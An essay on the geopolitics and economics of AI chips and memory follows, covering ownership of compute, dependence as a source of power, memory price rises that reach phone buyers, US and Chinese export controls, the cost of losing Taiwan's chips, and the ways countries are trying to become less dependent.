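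Ownership of AI processors is more concentrated than the cloud market as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in its own TPU processors. Nvidia's share of the processor market has probably fallen since 2025. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* found that TPU shipments, measured by computing power, doubled in a single quarter of 2026.

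### How dependence becomes power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a country power over any partner that would lose more if the trade stopped. His main example was Nazi Germany and its smaller neighbors. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Germany could threaten to stop trading with Bulgaria because it would lose little by doing so.

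The side that gains less from a trade can be the more dependent one if it has worse alternatives. On the $50 machine from the earlier example, the seller gains $20 and the buyer $30. Suppose another company offers the same machine for $55 and the seller has no other customer. Switching would then cost the buyer only $5, but the seller would lose its whole $20. The buyer can therefore demand a lower price, or a political favor that costs the seller almost $20.

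Memory makers have this kind of power during a shortage, because they can replace any customer who leaves. The advantage will shift to customers when the shortage ends and they can choose among suppliers. TSMC's power should last longer, because its customers can't switch as easily.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this idea from pairs of countries to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many networks have a few hubs that everyone else has to use. A government with authority over a hub can exclude its rivals (what Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect) or use the hub to watch them (the panopticon effect). In 2012 the United States and Europe used the chokepoint effect against Iran, when the banking network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

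The United States has authority over parts of the AI supply chain that it doesn't own. ASML is Dutch, but the light sources in its most advanced machines come from its American subsidiary in San Diego. In 2020 Washington required any company using American equipment to get a license before making chips designed by China's Huawei, and TSMC, which uses such equipment, stopped taking Huawei's orders. Companies that supply AI models can monitor users as well as cut them off. Anthropic could count the exchanges it attributed to Chinese distillers because every request passed through its systems.

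Farrell and Newman stress that a government also needs laws and agencies that let it use a hub. It must be politically free to do so as well. Taiwan's government could in principle restrict TSMC's exports to the United States, but it relies on American weapons and support to deter China.

### Higher prices for people who buy no AI

凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times as high as a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4 percent. Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026) found that revenue from flash storage, which keeps data when the power is off, rose by about 400 percent in a year and volume by 14 percent, so the average price was about 4.4 times as high. Because output grew so little, almost all of the added revenue was a transfer from buyers to memory makers.

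Most of this money didn't come from HBM. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from DDR, the standard memory in computers and servers, rose 500 percent. If Bernstein's estimate is right, HBM made up only about a seventh of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue. AI still explains much of the demand for ordinary memory, because AI agents use general-purpose processors as well as specialized ones. According to 凤凰网, AI data centers used to have four AI processors for each general-purpose one and now have two.

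Large buyers protect themselves with contracts. 董 reports that SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the largest cloud companies, for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually last five years, set a price range, and include deposits so that a customer can't easily walk away if prices fall.

Such contracts make shortages worse for buyers without them. Suppose memory makers produce 100 units and have promised 50. If an accident destroys 10 units, the buyers without contracts share 40 units instead of 50, a cut of 20 percent. If nobody had a contract, the average buyer would lose only 10 percent. Price caps have a similar effect. TrendForce says that caps in long-term contracts apply to about half of all DRAM purchases, so buyers without a cap absorb the largest price increases.

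Supply contracts can also keep out new competitors. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A smaller company could design a better processor but be unable to get enough memory or factory time to make it.

Phone buyers have little protection from high memory prices. DRAM averaged $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, so the 4 gigabytes of memory in a basic phone would cost about $60, and 8 gigabytes about $120. Phone makers probably pay less, because the average includes expensive HBM, but a company that sells phones for $150 can't absorb anything close to these costs. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that the average phone will cost about 29 percent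 more in 2026. IDC expects companies to ship 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. The AI boom will therefore make phones unaffordable for many people who don't use AI.

### When governments control access

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI processors and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since. A 25 percent fee on Nvidia's H200 processors was meant to let sales resume while giving the American government a share of the rent. On a $30,000 processor that costs $7,500 to make, the fee would be $7,500. If Nvidia paid it, the company would still make a gross profit of $15,000.

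The fee brings in nothing if nobody buys the processors. Nvidia's forecast for its current quarter includes no revenue from data center processors in China. This is partly because of American rules, but Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's processors in 2025. During a shortage, Nvidia loses little by giving up these sales, since it can use much of the same memory and factory capacity to make processors for other customers. Losing these sales will cost it more once supply catches up with demand.

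American controls can also interrupt access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Companies that had built products on them had to do without them for almost three weeks, until Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order around the same time disclaimed any licensing requirement. The risk of another interruption gives a foreign hospital or bank reason to pay less for an American model, or to keep another one ready.

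China also controls chokepoints. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, then suspended the new rules a month later as part of a truce with the United States. Each country can now seriously hurt the other's industry, though stockpiling metals takes much less time than building a chip factory.

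### What would losing Taiwan's chips cost?

Researchers have estimated the cost of a crisis over Taiwan in different ways:

| Estimate | Event | Cost | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | About $490 billion | Revenue lost by makers of electronic devices |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade of Taiwan | More than $2 trillion a year | Economic activity at risk, before sanctions or military escalation |
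| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade of Taiwan | About 5% of world GDP | First-year losses from chips, trade and financial markets |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War involving the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world GDP | The same, with much deeper cuts in trade |

Besides the loss of Taiwan's chips, the $10 trillion figure includes the destruction of Taiwan's wider economy, a collapse in trade between China and the West, and panic in financial markets. The lowest estimate is too narrow because it leaves out companies that use electronics to produce something else. Revenue is also a poor measure of what society loses, since it includes the cost of parts and labor, some of which companies could use elsewhere.

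All four estimates predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was slightly higher than in all of 2020. Losing Taiwan's factories would therefore cost the AI industry much more today than these studies assumed. The 2021 study estimated that replacing their capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion, and both figures are probably higher now.

If nobody could buy new processors, cloud companies might gain at first because they could charge much more for the ones they already own. Google would start with about a quarter of the world's AI compute. HBM makers would suffer even if their own factories kept running, because their memory is useless without processors from TSMC.

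For countries, a war would be sharply negative-sum. Bloomberg Economics estimated first-year losses of 40 percent of GDP for Taiwan, 16.7 percent for China and 6.7 percent for the United States. China's loss would be roughly $3 trillion and the United States' $1.9 trillion. An American government that counted only these two losses and had a rivalry coefficient (ψ) above about 0.6 would consider itself better off after the war. Few officials would accept that conclusion, so their actual ψ for economic losses is probably lower than their speeches about winning suggest.

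### What can countries do about it?

Governments and companies are trying to become less dependent in several ways, and each leaves them relying on someone else.

| Response | Reduces dependence on | Leaves dependence on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | Nvidia and foreign memory makers | Foreign chip-making equipment | Subsidies and weaker chips |
| American and Japanese factories | Factories in Taiwan | ASML, TSMC's expertise, Korean memory | Subsidies and higher production costs |
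| European AI gigafactories | American cloud companies | Nvidia and TSMC | About €30 billion |
| Gulf data centers | Data centers abroad | American processors and export licenses | The processors, plus political conditions |
| Open-weight models | Developers of closed models | Compute and future releases | Somewhat less capable models |

In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), though this compares the chips' rated speed, not their performance in practice. SMIC, China's largest foundry, increased its revenue by 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but 蘇 attributes this growth to PC parts, storage chips and supporting chips for AI servers, not to AI processors. SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several steps with older ones,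 which costs more and produces more faulty chips.

China has advanced faster in ordinary memory. 第一财经's *机构：新一代HBM价格将持续上涨 存储供应商四季度营收有望创新纪录* (2026) reports that CXMT, a Chinese company, raised its share of DRAM revenue from 5 to 9 percent in a year. Because total DRAM revenue grew almost fivefold, CXMT's must have risen about eightfold, to around $17 billion a quarter. The AI boom is paying for the expansion of a Chinese competitor to SK Hynix and Micron. However, CXMT's share was down from 10 percent the quarter before, and the research firm Counterpoint expects it to come under more pressure as rivals sell more of the latest HBM.

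The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, and companies can also claim a tax credit now worth 35 percent of their investment. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost 5 to 20 percent more than those from Taiwan. The extra cost would hardly affect the price of AI. In the earlier breakdown of a developer's spending, TSMC received $1.80 of every $24 that went to Nvidia, so even a 20 percent increase would add only 1.5 percent to the price of Nvidia's hardware.

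The subsidies look reasonable as insurance, under a generous assumption about how much damage American factories could prevent. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of losing access to Taiwan, and the factories would prevent $500 billion of the damage, they are worth $5 billion a year and would repay the $39 billion in subsidies in about eight years. But the factories can't prevent much damage on their own. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell processors made in Arizona, in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC also develops its new manufacturing processes in Taiwan.

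Japan promised TSMC up to about ¥1.2 trillion for two factories in Kumamoto, the first of which makes older kinds of chips for cars and cameras. By 2025 it had also promised about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a new company that plans to mass-produce some of the most advanced chips from 2027. Rapidus could become an alternative to TSMC, but it has never manufactured chips on a large scale.

The European Union plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centers, for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). They would give European researchers and companies computing power that an American cloud company couldn't switch off. But most of the equipment money would probably go to Nvidia and its suppliers, and the US government could restrict future sales. The budget is about a twentieth of what four American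 companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. A center that charges European companies more than Amazon does would need subsidies for as long as it operates.

In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting requirements. The two Gulf states now have more computing power at home, but they need Washington's approval to expand it and have promised large investments in the United States. In Hirschman's terms, they have become more dependent on one supplier in return for a bigger role in the industry.

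Open-weight models offer the cheapest protection against an order like the one Anthropic received in June, because no government can take back a model that a company has already downloaded. However, these models are somewhat less capable, users still need processors to run them, and a developer may not publish its next version. Many of the best open-weight models are also Chinese, so a company that switches to them partly exchanges one foreign supplier for another.

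### Do export controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution?

Supporters of export controls point to how little compute China has. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and this share had been falling. Colin Kahl's figure of about 10 percent is higher, but both imply a very large American lead. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the 60 largest AI data centers are in China. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that the controls have also significantly slowed China's ability to make chips. Babic and Wong quote him but disagree.

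Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia processors reached China in 2024, while Google had the equivalent of about five million at the end of 2025. Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, which these ownership figures don't include.

Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chip makers a protected market. A company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, adapt its software and report the faults, and Huawei can spend the revenue on its next processor. The controls also reduce the leverage that Babic and Wong see in chip sales. There is some evidence of a shift in research. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 213 papers that cited Huawei's Ascend 910 processor, up from 137 in 2025, although Nvidia remained dominant.

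Both sides can be right, because the controls may reduce China's compute now and make it more independent later. But China was spending heavily on its own chips years before 2022, so it would probably have tried to replace Nvidia anyway. The controls on chip-making equipment are easier to defend than those on processors, because if China can't make enough advanced processors of its own, extra demand for them mostly raises Huawei's prices.

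Whether export controls benefit the United States depends on timing more than either side usually admits. Suppose the controls halve China's compute until 2035 but also end its need for foreign processors that year instead of in 2040. The United States gains if the most important advances in AI come before 2035. If they come later, it has given up five years of sales and leverage for a lead that mattered little. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have a much stronger case for controls than people who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy.

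### Does mutual dependence prevent war?

Some Taiwanese leaders have called the chip industry a "silicon shield" because attacking Taiwan would wreck China's own electronics industry, and because the United States has a strong economic reason to defend the island. Bloomberg's estimate that a war would cost China a sixth of its GDP supports the idea.

But dependence can also make a country more willing to fight. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence encourages peace only while a country expects trade to continue. If the country expects to lose access to something essential, it may attack while it still can. In 1941 Japan got most of its oil from the United States. Washington cut off the supply that summer, and Japan went to war with the United States before the end of the year.

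Export controls weaken the silicon shield on China's side. If TSMC can't make advanced AI processors for Chinese companies, China has less to lose if TSMC's factories are destroyed, and might even see an advantage in it because America's AI industry would suffer more. China would still lose Taiwan's other chips and much of its trade with the West, and those losses make up most of the cost in Bloomberg's war scenario. Factories in Arizona could weaken the shield on America's side by making Taiwan less important to the American economy. But they would also make China's threats less frightening, so it is hard to say whether the factories make war more or less likely.
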